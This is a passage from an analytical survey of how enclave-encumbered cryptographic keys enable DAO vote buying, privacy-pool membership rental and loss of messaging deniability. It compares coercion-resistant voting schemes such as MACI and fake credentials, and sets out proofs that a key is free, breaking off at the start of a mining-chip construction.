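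In their example, a whale has 256 tokens, which would give him a weight of √256 = 16. He keeps 4 tokens and lends 4 to each of 63 vote sellers. The 64 accounts each have a weight of √4 = 2, so he now controls a weight of 128, or eight times as much. More generally, spreading T tokens evenly over n accounts gives

n × √(T/n) = √(nT)

which is √n times the original weight.

The whale lends 252 tokens to strangers. This would normally be reckless, but the strangers' keys are encumbered, so the wallet can enforce both the vote and the return of the tokens. The identity check passes because there really are 64 different people.

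Lending helps the whale most when the sellers have few tokens of their own. If each of the 63 sellers already held 12 tokens, the same formula shows that the whale could buy their votes without lending anything and control a total weight of about 234, including his own 16. Lending each seller 4 tokens would raise this only to 254. The loans may also be detectable, since token transfers are public and 63 equal transfers shortly before a vote would look odd.

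Austgen and colleagues say that a similar attack works on quadratic funding, which divides a pot of money in a way that favours projects with many small contributors. Systems that give each person one vote are also exposed to vote buying. The encumbered key can be a credential from an identity system such as Worldcoin or Gitcoin Passport, which certifies that an account belongs to a distinct person. That certification can be accurate even if the person has sold her vote.

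### Renting a place in a privacy pool

A privacy pool is a group of cryptocurrency users whose transactions outsiders cannot trace to individual members. A pool can require members to prove that they aren't on a sanctions list, such as the one kept by the US Office of Foreign Assets Control. A member can then assure a bank or trading partner that she is not under sanctions without revealing which transactions are hers.

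Austgen and colleagues describe how a member of a pool that screens for sanctions could rent out her place. Alice's encumbered address belongs to the pool. Mallory, who cannot join, expects money from another address. Alice sets a policy that gives Mallory control of 99% of whatever arrives from that address and leaves her 1% as a fee, and neither can take the other's share. On a payment of $100,000, Alice would earn $1,000 and Mallory could send the other $99,000 wherever he likes.

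The pool checked Alice, and she passed honestly. Its rules don't cover who controls the money at her address afterwards, so a bank that accepts membership as evidence of compliance is relying on something the pool never checked. Alice still takes some risk, because her address receives the money on a public blockchain. If investigators already suspect the address that sent it, they have a reason to question her, and her ignorance of what Mallory did with his share may not be much of a defence.

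### Private messages that become evidence

Renters pay to use a key, but encumbrance can also be valuable because it restricts what the key's owner can do, as research on private messaging shows.

During the 2016 US presidential election, attackers published the emails of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. Mail servers had signed many of the emails, so readers could confirm that these were genuine. Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan report in *The Undeniable Truth* (2018) that secure messaging apps then gained many new users, with downloads of Signal up 400%. Signal is designed to provide deniability, which means that the recipient of a message can be sure who sent it but can't prove this to anyone else.

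Kelkar and colleagues explain that the two parties each hold enough key material to forge the whole conversation. If Alice shows a judge a transcript, Bob can reply that she could have written his half. Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019), in *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation*, showed how Alice can use an enclave to rebut this. She generates her temporary key inside an enclave program that will not let her forge messages from Bob, then uses attestation to prove to the judge that she could not have written them. Bob's software works normally, and he cannot tell that he has lost his deniability.

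Three researchers at Aalto University describe defences that use only cryptography and work against some attackers, and others that use enclaves and can stop the attack completely. In the simplest enclave defence, a program attests that the user's key is also in ordinary memory, where she could use it to forge a transcript.

How much Bob has lost depends on whom Alice wants to convince. Leiken and Park, of New York University, argue that courts have always dealt with forgeable evidence, and that deniable messaging does not change how they weigh it. A court could have believed Alice without an enclave, based on witnesses and circumstances. A newspaper or a stranger buying leaked messages may have only the transcript, so the attestation is probably more useful to them. The enclave could also help create a market in private conversations, because sellers could prove that the messages were authentic.

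An assessor's list therefore needs to include abilities as well as rights. Deniability depends on Alice being able to forge messages, so it fails if she can prove she has given up that ability. Coercion resistance similarly depends on a voter being able to disobey.

### Legitimate uses

*Liquefaction* treats which uses count as attacks as subjective, but several of its examples are plainly useful. One is a confidential treasury, which ConstitutionDAO lacked at its auction. Austgen and colleagues suggest that members of a bidding group could leave their contributions in their own encumbered wallets. Rivals would see only ordinary, apparently unconnected addresses and could not add up the group's budget. The group would still need a way to recruit contributors without announcing the total.

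Encumbrance can also protect against dusting, in which someone sends tainted money to an address to make its owner look suspicious. A wallet can permanently lock the money and prove that it did, so the owner can show that she never benefited from it.

Encumbered keys could even help privacy pools, which hide their members less well as people leave. Austgen and colleagues propose a policy that requires members to keep a minimum balance at their addresses for some time. This relies on the same power to restrict a key that Alice uses to rent out her membership, so a general ban on encumbered keys would prevent both the renting and the policy.

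### Reputations and AI agents

*Liquefaction* lists reputation systems among those its method could corrupt. A reputation attached to a key records what someone has done with that key. It helps predict future behaviour only if the same person keeps making the decisions, and a rental can change who decides without altering the record. The owner has some reason to choose her renters carefully, because one who cheats will damage the rating she is renting out. She can also restrict what they may sign. But if she plans to abandon the identity anyway, she has little to lose by renting it to a fraudster.

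This research is mainly about keys that people hold, so applying it to AI agents is an inference. An agent that trades or makes agreements under its own key could earn a rating in the same way. The rating would not show which model was using the key or who was instructing it, so the agent's operator could switch to a cheaper model, or rent the key to somebody else's agent, and customers would still see the old rating. Operators can also create keys in large numbers and encumber each one from the start, so renters would not have to worry about copies made before the key was encumbered.

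Remote attestation can help by showing that a key belongs to a particular program, so customers would notice if the operator replaced the program. But the same program can later take instructions from someone else, and whoever rents the right to instruct it also benefits from its reputation.

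## Estimating the price of a bribe

A briber will compare the cost of the votes with what he would gain from the result. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, reports the term "governance extractable value" for this gain. An assessor can often find the amount in the proposal, which specifies how much money would leave the treasury and who would get it. The price of the votes is harder to estimate because it depends on both the terms of the briber's offer and how much voters care about the result.

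### The seller's loss

Austgen and colleagues assume that a voter sells once the payment exceeds what she loses by the change. They measure her interest in dollars and make it symmetrical, so if a yes result is worth u to her, a no result is worth −u. Turning yes into no costs her 2u, and the price of her vote is

price (yes to no) = max(2u + ε, 0)

where ε is a small extra sum that makes selling better than refusing. A voter with u = $50 costs $100 plus ε. A voter who clearly prefers no has a negative u, so she costs nothing. The total is the sum over all the voters the briber needs, and he would naturally start with the cheapest.

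The formula uses the value of the outcome that the seller gives up. A later proof about quadratic voting in the same paper gets the sign wrong by using the value of the outcome being bought. With that sign, the briber's opponents would sell their votes for free and his supporters would charge a high price. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) repeats the correct definition given above.

The model can overstate the price of a bribe because it assumes the briber buys a majority of all tokens, which guarantees the result however everyone else votes. A briber can usually win with fewer. In an example from the 2023 paper, whales with 12.6% of the tokens can defeat a proposal that the other voters favour by two to one when holders of half the tokens don't vote.

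The estimate can also be too low, because the briber can avoid paying his existing supporters only if he knows who they are. If he offers a bribe to strangers, his supporters can collect it too.

The largest correction concerns the chance that one vote matters. The formula charges the full loss, as if each seller decided the result alone. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, a study of bribery where votes carry different weights, derive a more realistic condition. A voter who would lose L from the briber's outcome sells when

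b ≥ Δ × L / α

Here b is the bribe, Δ is the voter's pivotality (the amount by which her vote changes the probability of the result), and α is the bribe margin (the amount by which voting as instructed raises her chance of being paid). With L = $100, a 1% chance of being decisive (Δ = 0.01) and payment only for compliance (α = 1), her price is $1. If the briber can barely tell how she voted and α falls to 0.1, her price rises to $10.

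α is 1 when ballots are public. Secret ballots should lower it, but when votes are weighted, the totals can still reveal how people voted, because often only one combination of holdings adds up to the published figure. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this on 3,844 past DAO votes, treating the ballots as secret. The totals alone revealed at least one voter's choice in 81% of the votes, and every voter's choice in 29%. An encumbered key should bring α close to 1 even when the totals reveal nothing, because the buyer controls the ballot.

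### Paying only for decisive votes

A briber can cut the price much further by promising real compensation only to sellers whose votes prove decisive. Austgen and colleagues trace these pivotal bribes to the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who first circulated the idea in 2000. Blockchain developers know a version of it as the P + epsilon attack, which Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described.

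Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, uses three neighbours voting on whether to sell their shared green to a developer. A larger group shows the arithmetic better. Suppose that 101 people vote on a proposal that would cost each of them $100, and that 51 yes votes will pass it. The briber offers everyone one cent for a yes vote, plus $100 if that vote proves decisive. Each voter faces three possibilities:

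- At most 49 of the others vote yes. The proposal fails whatever she does, and a yes earns her a cent.
- Exactly 50 of the others vote yes. Her yes passes the proposal and costs her $100, but she receives $100.01.
- At least 51 of the others vote yes. The proposal passes whatever she does, and a yes earns her a cent.

Each voter is a cent better off voting yes, whatever the others do. If all 101 vote yes for this reason, the proposal passes unanimously, so no single vote is decisive. The briber pays a total of $1.01 for a result that costs the voters $10,100.

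Dal Bó shows that the method works for groups of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. The briber doesn't need to approach everyone. If 52 voters sell, one more than a majority, no single vote is decisive and the bribes total 52 cents. A bribed vote can be close or unanimous, so the margin of victory is weak evidence of whether votes were bought. Talking to each other doesn't help the voters, because each still gains by breaking a promise to vote no.

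The briber needs $5,100.51 in reserve, because if exactly 51 people comply, all of them are decisive and he owes each of them $100.01. Buying 51 votes at full price would cost the same amount, but with pivotal bribes he expects to get most of the money back.

### What the enclave adds, and how the offer can fail

Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps his promises, and gives the example of a large corporation that has dealt with legislatures for decades and has a reputation to protect. An anonymous briber has no such reputation, so he needs a program that locks up the $5,100.51 before anyone votes. An ordinary smart contract is enough where ballots are public, and an enclave mainly adds secrecy. The enclave matters more where ballots are secret, because Dal Bó finds that a briber who sees only the result cannot single out the decisive voters and has to spend about $5,100. The version published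 in 2007 calls the ability to reward decisive votes differently "a key condition". A program that holds the sellers' keys can use their votes and the published totals to work out whose votes were decisive.

If voters doubt that the $100 will be paid, the cent is their only incentive to sell, and the game has more than one equilibrium (an outcome in which nobody gains by changing her own vote). In one, everybody sells because everybody expects the others to sell. In another, exactly 50 people sell and 51 refuse. Any of the 51 who switched to yes would pass the proposal and lose $100 to gain a cent, while the 50 sell because they expect the proposal to fail anyway. The briber spends 50 cents without getting the proposal passed. Which outcome occurs depends on what voters expect of each other, but a believable promise of $100 removes the second one.

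The cent also matters because if the briber offers only the $100 for a decisive vote, everyone refusing the bribe becomes an equilibrium alongside everyone accepting it.

Voters can also raise the price before the briber arrives by signing contracts that reward no votes and penalize yes votes. Dal Bó calculates that these contracts can push the price up to the briber's entire gain, but they require money and a means of enforcement, which he suggests political parties partly provide. A rule allowing any member to demand unanimity would force the briber to compensate all 101 voters, for about $10,100 in total, but it would also let any member block any proposal.

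The price also stops being near zero if voting yes has a downside for the voter whatever the result. Dal Bó has in mind a guilty conscience or angry constituents. Someone selling a vote through an enclave would face transaction fees, the trouble of setting up a wallet and the risk of being caught. If every voter wants an extra $2 to make up for this, the total for 101 votes rises from $1.01 to $203.01.

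| Offer | Bill if the plan works | Largest possible bill |
|---|---|---|
| $100.01 each to 51 voters | $5,100.51 | $5,100.51 |
| 1 cent each to 101 voters, plus $100 if decisive | $1.01 | $5,100.51 |
| 1 cent each to 52 voters, plus $100 if decisive | $0.52 | $5,100.51 |
| $2.01 each to 101 voters, plus $100 if decisive | $203.01 | $5,202.51 |

An assessor can treat the first row as a cautious upper estimate and the last as a lower one. They are so far apart because the two offers account differently for the risk that a seller's vote is decisive. In the last row, almost all the money compensates sellers for their inconvenience, so the assessor should put more effort into estimating that inconvenience than into measuring how strongly people feel about the proposal.

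### Apathy and scattered votes

Many token holders don't care about most proposals. Austgen and colleagues call a voter apathetic if her interest in the result is no larger than ε in either direction. Her price is then at most 3ε, which can be close to zero. They call the combined tokens of these non-voters the "inactivity whale", because they often add up to a majority, and they argue that all the apathetic holders would rationally accept a bribe. However, the briber needs about twice as many idle votes as opposing votes to overturn the same margin, because recruiting a non-voter only adds a vote to his side, while converting an opponent also removes one from the other side.

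Scattered ownership also lowers the price per vote, because small holders assume their votes won't decide the outcome, while a whale knows that hers may and charges more for it. Two passages in the 2023 paper seem to conflict on this point, with decentralization lowering the cost of bribery in one and raising it in the other. They are consistent if the first refers to the bribes and the second to the work of organizing them. To buy votes from 10,000 small holders, a briber needs a standard offer, automatic payment and some way to keep them from exposing him, all of which a Dark DAO would supply. The same reasoning links bribery to voting-bloc entropy, the paper's measure of decentralization.

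Quadratic voting can make bribery even cheaper. It gives small accounts more weight, so a briber gets more influence for the same money if their owners care no more about the result than before. If the owners start to care more, they charge more for their votes, and the briber may gain nothing.

### Prices on the open market

The team at LobbyFi, the service that leases out voting power, usually charges 1% of the expected financial gain when a proposal has an identifiable beneficiary, according to DefiLlama. Support for a grant worth $1 million to its recipient would therefore cost about $10,000. For other proposals, the team starts from what it would cost to get the votes another way, such as by borrowing tokens, and sets a lower price of 1 to 2%. In the Arbitrum sale that CryptoSlate reported, the buyer paid roughly 0.15% of the tokens' value.

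LobbyFi can sell the whole bloc of votes at a fixed price in Ether, or hold an auction in which supporters and opponents of a proposal bid against each other. The side with the higher total wins if the bids reach a minimum. Otherwise LobbyFi abstains, which still counts towards the quorum. Token holders can withdraw their votes from the service at any time.

In September 2025, Breckenridge and colleagues estimated that LobbyFi accounted for 8 to 14% of the votes on major Arbitrum proposals. They also estimated that vote buying at Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange governed by its token holders, was worth more than $250 million.

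Such low prices fit a market where sellers are apathetic, but they don't show what a harmful vote would cost. LobbyFi's team can refuse to sell votes on proposals it considers harmful or extractive, and by default it then votes against them. Someone trying to empty a treasury therefore can't rely on buying these votes at 1%, and LobbyFi may cast the whole bloc against the proposal.

This weakens the objection that nobody needs secrecy where vote buying is tolerated. The objection holds for a company seeking a grant, which can buy votes openly and defend the purchase, but a hostile buyer has more to lose from publicity. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes a case in which many people voted no at the last minute after a prominent member raised the alarm. An open auction also lets opponents outbid the buyer. If hardly anyone votes,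 as in the BonkDAO attack, he can buy tokens on the market instead of running a secret bribery campaign. Secrecy is worth most to him when the proposal is harmful and enough voters would turn out to stop it if they knew.

Open services can also make bribery cheaper. Event Horizon pays people to delegate their tokens to a common pool, and holders of voting passes decide how the pool votes. DefiLlama notes that the pass holders who vote control the entire pool, so each has more power when fewer take part. When turnout is low, a briber might need to win over only a few pass holders to control a large bloc of votes.

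### The sceptics' case

One reason to doubt the threat is that few DAOs seem to be suitable targets. *On the Centralization of Governance Power* found that the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power in 39 DAOs, or 81.3% of its sample. Breckenridge and colleagues reached a similar view from 3,582 proposals in 30 DAOs. They tried to make bribery more expensive by adding random noise to the published totals while keeping the winner correct. This helped little in most cases because whales were so dominant, but it raised the cost of bribery about fourfold where at least five voters would have had to switch to change the result. Both results fit the earlier judgement of Austgen and colleagues that a briber today usually needs only a few people.

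Some of those few people may still be cheap to bribe. The 2026 study found that delegation concentrates voting power in a small number of addresses, and a delegate receives votes without owning the tokens behind them. If a bad decision halves the token's price, a delegate with few tokens of her own loses mainly her reputation.

Token holders who help to loot a DAO reduce the value of their own tokens, so sceptics also argue that they should demand large bribes. In the model, suppose that a thief takes V from the treasury and the tokens together lose L in value. Fully compensating the holders of a bare majority costs him about L/2. If the tokens lose only what he stole, he pays about V/2 and keeps the other half. Full compensation makes the theft unprofitable only when the tokens lose more than twice what he takes. Losses that large are possible, since a scandal can destroy much more value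 than the treasury held.

Small holders, however, may not ask for full compensation, because each expects the theft to succeed or fail without her. Snapshot's usual counting rule also lets a vote seller sell her tokens after the proposal appears and still deliver the vote. The argument is much stronger for whales, whose votes are often decisive and who may find large holdings hard to sell quickly. Where whales dominate, a thief may have to pay nearly the full price for their votes.

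The sceptics' best argument for the near future is that moving to an encumbered wallet is inconvenient. At 2023 prices, the transfer fee alone was far more than the one cent in the example, and a person with $50 in tokens might reasonably refuse a bribe of even a few dollars. But if she already uses such a wallet for another reason, she has done most of the work of moving, and taking a bribe costs her almost nothing in fees.

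## Testing a voting scheme against encumbered keys

Even a cheap bribe is wasted if the seller can take the money and still vote as she likes. Designers of electronic elections have tried for decades to make this possible. An assessor can test their schemes by asking whether a voter can still secretly defy the briber if an enclave created her key. She must be able to cast a different ballot (freedom) without the briber being able to tell (concealment). Most designers worked on concealment and assumed that voters had freedom.

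### Public and encrypted ballots

Everyone can see how votes are cast in a public token vote, so a seller can cheat only by changing her vote after she has the money. An encumbered key prevents this. Austgen and colleagues believed in 2023 that every DAO voting platform then in use was vulnerable. Requiring unencumbered keys would not protect a public vote, because the buyer could wait until voting closes to pay.

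Encrypting the ballots hides votes from outsiders but does not stop a buyer with a willing seller. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) describes a common design in which each voter encrypts her choice, signs the result and posts it on a public board. A group of servers then shuffles the ballots and decrypts them, so that nobody can match a vote to a voter. Even without an enclave, a buyer can encrypt the vote himself and check that the seller posts exactly that ballot, or he can take her private key and check it against her public one.

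Other schemes add up the encrypted votes and decrypt only the total. *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025), which proposes phone voting based on a European digital identity, does this. It claims receipt-freeness on the grounds that nothing the protocol produces reveals the vote, though it calls perfect coercion resistance an open challenge. The receipt-freeness claim looks too strong. The voter's phone generates a random number and uses it to encrypt her vote. If she gives that number to the buyer, he can encrypt "yes" with it and check whether the result matches her ballot. An honest app could delete the number, but a voter selling her vote can run different software that keeps it.

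### Receipt-free schemes

A receipt-free scheme prevents a voter from proving how she voted, but it usually relies on her casting her ballot alone, over a channel that nobody can tap. *TEEvil* (2019), which designs a market for renting online accounts through enclaves, describes receipt-freeness as "completely ineffective" against such a market. The enclave holds the seller's credentials and votes in her place, so the buyer doesn't need a receipt.

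Juels and colleagues had already found weaknesses that don't involve enclaves. Besides forcing voters to abstain or surrender their keys, a coercer can make them submit random ballots. Suppose 1,000 voters favour his opponent by 800 to 200. If they all vote at random between the two candidates, the expected result is 500 to 500, removing the opponent's 600-vote lead without the coercer learning how anyone voted.

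### Fake credentials

Juels and colleagues proposed a scheme that instead lets a voter deceive the coercer with a fake credential. Registrars check who may vote and give each voter a secret credential, σ. They also publish a roll listing each voter's name beside an encrypted copy of her credential. To vote, she encrypts her choice and σ and posts them anonymously. After voting closes, the talliers shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted credentials with the roll without learning whose they are. They count the ballots that match and discard the rest.

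A coerced voter can make up a credential and give it to the coercer. The coercer can vote with it, but he cannot tell that the talliers discarded his ballot. The voter then votes with her real credential, σ, and because she votes anonymously, he cannot tell whether she voted.

The scheme has some practical limits. The number of discarded ballots is public, so a buyer who has collected 500 credentials and sees exactly 500 discarded ballots will know that all the sellers cheated him. Other people therefore need to submit fake ballots as cover. The talliers' work grows with the square of the number of voters. Write-in candidates are also unsafe, because a coercer can order a voter to write in a random string of letters and then look for it in the published results.

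The scheme depends on a coercer being unable to tell a real credential from a fake, and an enclave can be used to attack this protection. *TEEvil* explains that the enclave's program can require the record of the voter's exchange with the registrars, which identifies the credential they issued. Juels and colleagues assume that the voter can delete this record. A coerced voter would want to delete it, but a voter selling their vote has a reason to keep it.

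Proving that the voter has complete knowledge of her credential solves only part of the problem. If Alice can use σ outside the enclave, Mallory no longer has exclusive control of her vote. But a program that took part in registration can still confirm to Mallory that σ is real, so Alice cannot fool him with a fake. Kelkar and colleagues leave open whether there is an easy way to restore coercion resistance to such schemes. They suggest also moving everything the voter does into an enclave program. This would work in theory, but every voting scheme would need its own program, and voters would have to trust much more code.

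In-person registration avoids the difficulty if the voter cannot bring the enclave with her. *TRIP* (2022) describes a system in which a voter creates her real and fake credentials at a registration office without a trusted device. A kiosk in a private booth prints them on paper. At home, she can type any of them into an enclave, and the program cannot determine whether it is the real one. A phone that recorded the session in the booth would defeat this protection, so officials have to keep such devices out. *TRIP* also presents a preliminary usability study as evidence that ordinary people could use the system.

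### Voting again

Other schemes let a voter obey the coercer while he is watching and vote again later, with only the last ballot counting. To revote, she needs a working key, enough time before voting closes, and a way to hide the second ballot. An encumbered key defeats this protection because the enclave will not sign a second ballot. Kelkar and colleagues conclude that proof of complete knowledge can restore it, since the voter could then sign the second ballot outside the enclave.

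Estonia allows re-voting in its online elections and relies on keys that the state distributes, mainly on identity cards, so a seller can't create her voting key in an enclave. She could still give up her ability to re-vote by lending the card and its PIN to a buyer until voting closes, but this is a cruder method and leaves her without the card.

A coercer can also wait until the last minute, when the voter has no time to override him. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in Loki, a protocol meant to withstand coercion, and argues that the voter needs to have agreed on a secret in advance. In its protocol, a server compares the secret in the latest ballot with the one on file. If they differ, the server posts a re-encrypted copy of an earlier vote, with a proof that doesn't reveal whether the secrets matched. The voter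 can therefore appear to obey by casting the demanded vote with the wrong secret.

This helps a voter whose coercer arrives late, but a vote seller might involve the enclave from the beginning. If the enclave's program is present when she agrees on the secret, it can make sure the ballot contains the right one. Searches in October 2026 found no scheme from 2025 or 2026 claimed to withstand bribery through enclaves.

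### MACI and secret key changes

*Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, a 2019 post by Vitalik Buterin, proposes a blockchain voting system, MACI, in which voters can secretly replace their keys. MACI starts with a public list of the voters' keys. During the vote, people post encrypted messages that only an operator can read. Each message either casts a vote or replaces the sender's key. The operator processes the messages in order and ignores any not signed with the sender's current key. The operator then publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the rules were followed but doesn't reveal the messages.

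Suppose Alice secretly replaces her key K₁ with K₂, then uses K₁ to sign a vote for Bob. She can prove to Mallory that the message contains a vote for Bob, but not that K₁ was still valid when she sent it, so Mallory doesn't know whether the operator counted the vote. Alice can cast her real vote with K₂.

Alice must trust the operator to keep her secret, because he could tell Mallory everything. *Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure*, an early specification by WhiteHat, Tan and colleagues, confirms that a dishonest operator can destroy collusion resistance but cannot censor votes or falsify the result.

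The order of messages can also let a buyer verify a vote. A reader of Buterin's post noticed that whoever sends the first message can vote and then switch to a key that nobody holds. The buyer can see that no earlier message could have cancelled the vote and no later one can change it. Buterin replied that voting software could replace every voter's key as soon as voting begins, or that the operator could accept key changes privately beforehand.

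Each voter also pays a deposit that anyone with her key can take, which discourages her from giving out copies. This deterrent is much weaker if the buyer's copy goes into an enclave program that will never claim the deposit. If the original key was created in an enclave, the program can also allow her to switch only to keys that the buyer knows.

Buterin lists both attacks among the problems his design does not solve. He expected the people who admit voters to check that each voter could print out her key on demand, and he sketched an in-person test for this. Kelkar and colleagues agree that proof of complete knowledge would restore MACI's resistance to bribery. They add that MACI doesn't strictly meet the formal definition of coercion resistance, because a voter who shares her key can end up in a race with the recipient to replace it.

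*Liquefaction* overstates its case when it claims that no influential coercion-resistant design, including MACI, contemplates key encumbrance, and that Dark DAOs "effectively break all of them". Buterin foresaw the attack, even though MACI can't prevent it by itself, and the analysis in *TEEvil* makes an exception for in-person registration.

### Keys that nobody saw being made

Academic voting schemes usually rely on officials to issue credentials. In the scheme of Juels and colleagues, the registrars generate the credentials together, so a voter can't bring one generated in her own enclave. Most blockchain votes are permissionless, so anyone can join with a key that she made herself without a trusted party watching. Checking her identity doesn't show whether a program controls her key.

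In their 2018 Hacking Distributed post, Daian and co-authors used this difference to argue that permissionless electronic voting requires trusted hardware. In support, they quoted Juels and colleagues on a trusted third party that generates keys, but the quoted sentence is about the talliers' keys, not the voters'. The argument still holds despite this mistake, because voters in that scheme depend on registrars for their credentials.

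If voters make their own keys, a briber can pay them to do so in an enclave. A scheme that relies on voters' freedom therefore needs evidence that they have unrestricted access to their keys. According to Daian and co-authors, only trusted hardware can provide that evidence.

Miers, Naor and Juels, in *Bribery-Resistant Voting Schemes for Smart Contracts*, a follow-up written with Daian, outline a scheme built on this idea. A voter uses an enclave once, at registration, to show that honest software generated her key. She can then submit one real ballot and as many fake ones as she likes. An election authority tests each ballot and issues an encrypted 1 if it is real or an encrypted 0 if it is fake. If a candidate receives two real ballots and one fake one, anyone can add the encrypted numbers, and the authority decrypts the total:

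1 + 0 + 1 = 2

The authority also proves that it tested the ballots correctly. It could leak which ballots were fake or refuse to publish the result, but it could not alter the count. If someone broke the enclaves completely, the count would still be correct and the votes private, but bribery would be possible again.

The claim that trusted hardware is necessary applies only to resisting bribery, not to counting votes correctly, and only where voters make their own keys. In a reply to readers, Miers and colleagues agree that designers have many more options if nobody bribes voters at registration, as in a senate whose members are honest when they register.

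Even an open vote does not require trusted hardware such as an enclave, though it does need some physical evidence that the voter's key is free. Kelkar and colleagues, who include Daian, later showed that a voter can demonstrate free access to a key with an ordinary cryptocurrency mining chip, which makes no attestations.

Trusted hardware may also not be enough. One reader imagined a briber who pays voters to lock their enclaves inside a programmable vault. The vault would let them vote only as he allows, and would release the enclaves if he failed to pay. Miers and colleagues accept that another layer of hardware can always defeat the one below it, but think only one layer is practical for now. An enclave wallet still lets the seller spend her money, but few people would put up with a vault. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) still describes practical coercion resistance in DAO voting as a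 critical open problem.

### What secret ballots hide

Secret ballots let people vote against an employer, a friend or a large token holder without fear of retaliation. DAOs are increasingly interested in them, and Breckenridge and colleagues cite the 2025 announcement of "permanent shielded voting" by Shutter, which develops encrypted voting.

Ballot secrecy can also protect a briber who uses enclaves. *TEEvil* points out that officials cannot easily distinguish a voter using a legitimate voting device from an enclave that votes on its own. Even if they identified the bought ballots, they could not connect them to the sellers. With public ballots, an investigator can at least look for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of new wallets that always vote alike.

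Verifiability, another standard feature of electronic elections, creates a similar problem. Most schemes let a voter check that officials recorded her ballot correctly, so an enclave acting as the voter can make the same check for the buyer. The enclave can confirm that there was no earlier ballot if only the first counts, or no later one if only the last counts.

Secrecy does let the organizers enrol fake voters in the market and sell votes that don't count, because the buyer would struggle to identify the fake voters.

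Secret ballots are probably worth the loss of evidence for a DAO whose members face social pressure and mostly use ordinary wallets. If encumbered wallets are common, secrecy may help bribers more than it helps voters unless the DAO also requires proof that keys are unencumbered.

The table assumes that the briber's program has been involved since the voter created or received her key. The last column shows what changes if she must prove complete knowledge of that key.

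| Scheme | Assumption behind its protection | Result under encumbrance | With proof of complete knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public token vote | None, since anyone can read the ballots | Fails | Still fails, because the buyer can pay after the close |
| Encrypted ballots | The voter will not help the buyer | Fails | Still fails, because she can prove what she sent |
| Receipt-free voting | The voter casts her own ballot, unobserved | Fails | Still exposed, because she can sell the key itself |
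| Fake credentials from Juels and colleagues, remote registration | The buyer cannot tell which credential is real | Fails if the seller shares the registration record | Open problem: the buyer loses exclusive use but can still identify the real credential |
| Fake credentials, registration in person, as in *TRIP* | Nobody records what happens in the booth | Holds | Not needed |
| Re-voting | The voter can secretly vote again before the close | Fails | Protection returns |
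| MACI | The voter can secretly change her key, and the operator is honest | Fails | Protection mostly returns, but a shared key can still lead to a race |
| Enclave registration, from Miers and colleagues | The enclaves are sound, and the authority keeps its secrets | Should hold against a single layer of hardware | Already part of the scheme |

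## Requiring proof that a key is free

Re-voting schemes and MACI regain most of their protection if voters can prove that no program restricts their keys. Signing a random message would not prove this, because an enclave could sign it for the voter. An enclave can also help her pass a proof of knowledge, which is a stricter cryptographic test.

### Why an ordinary proof of knowledge fails

In the best-known proof of knowledge, the Schnorr protocol, a voter shows that she knows the private key k behind her public key K = gᵏ. Here g is a public value in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work back from K to k. The protocol has three steps:

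- The voter picks a secret random number r and sends a = gʳ.
- The verifier replies with a random challenge, c.
- The voter sends s = r + c·k, and the verifier checks that gˢ = a·Kᶜ.

One response reveals nothing about k, because r hides it, but two responses with the same r reveal k. Suppose r = 10 and k = 6. The challenge 3 produces the response 28, and the challenge 7 produces 52. Anyone who sees both can calculate k = (52 − 28) / (7 − 3) = 6.

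Cryptographers use this fact to define knowledge. A prover knows k if someone with full control of her machine could get one response, rewind the machine to the moment after it sent a, and get a second response to a different challenge. The definition treats the prover as a single machine, so if Alice and an enclave produce the proof together, the imagined rewinding covers both of them and the pair meets the definition. But Alice cannot actually rewind the enclave, which generates a new r each time. She has proved that the key exists somewhere in the system, but not that she can use it freely. The same problem arises when a committee holds the key in shares.

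Even sending the key to the verifier would not prove that the key is free. Kelkar and colleagues point out that two holders of key shares could jointly compute the encrypted message containing the key. If the verifier also runs in an enclave, nobody can ever read the whole key.

### What counts as complete knowledge

Complete knowledge of a key means being able to use it for any purpose. To prove it, under the definition in Kelkar and colleagues, the prover must use a particular resource, such as a piece of hardware, and the data she sends to it must expose the key on a channel that can be read. The definition calls whoever reads this channel the eavesdropper. Normally that is the voter herself, watching the data pass through her own computer. The main requirement, forced revelation, is that for any prover

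Pr[verifier accepts] < Pr[eavesdropper obtains the key] + negl

where negl is a negligibly small probability. The eavesdropper cannot rewind anything, so the voter can run it as an ordinary program. The inequality has to hold for all hardware that it is practical to build, so a new product could make a sound scheme unsound.

The definition guarantees only that someone can obtain the key. If Alice's enclave sends its data to hardware that another person owns, that person can recover the key, but Alice may not be able to. Kelkar and colleagues argue that the guarantee still deters bribery, since a voter would not take a bribe if doing so gave someone else the key to her money.

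A briber must also be unable to tell whether Alice has recovered her key. Otherwise, he might offer to pay her only if she didn't recover it. She could then free the key only by giving up the bribe, so the key would stay encumbered. Kelkar and colleagues call this missing property eavesdropper undetectability, but they think a briber is unlikely to have a practical way to detect the recovery.

### An enclave that confirms release

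The simpler of their two constructions uses one enclave to show that another does not control the voter's key. It extends the defence that Gunn and colleagues proposed for private messaging. The voter installs a small public program in an enclave and gives it her private key as plain text. The program checks that the private key matches her public key and outputs a statement that the key has been exposed. The hardware signs the statement, and the verifier checks the signature and the identity of the program. In a variant, the program creates the key itself and reveals it to her on demand.

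If a briber's enclave already holds Alice's key, it would have to release the key to her computer before she could enter it into the checking program, which accepts only plain text. The enclave could avoid releasing the key by running the checking program inside itself and producing a genuine attestation. The security proof assumes that nobody can practically run one enclave inside another. If people learned to nest enclaves, but only to a limited depth, the verifier could require a proof from the deepest level.

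The verifier must also trust the chip maker and the chip. An attacker who can forge attestations can certify encumbered keys as free. Breaking the chips doesn't necessarily give voters back control of their keys, because the person who can break an enclave may not be the one whose key is inside it.

### A timed puzzle on mining hardware

The other construction needs no attestation. It uses an ASIC, a chip built for one task, of the type used to mine Bitcoin by computing hashes. These chips are far faster than ordinary processors and accept only unencrypted input. The verifier sets a puzzle too large for enclaves to solve in time, so the prover has to send data to the mining chip in a form she can read.

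Each round works as follows:

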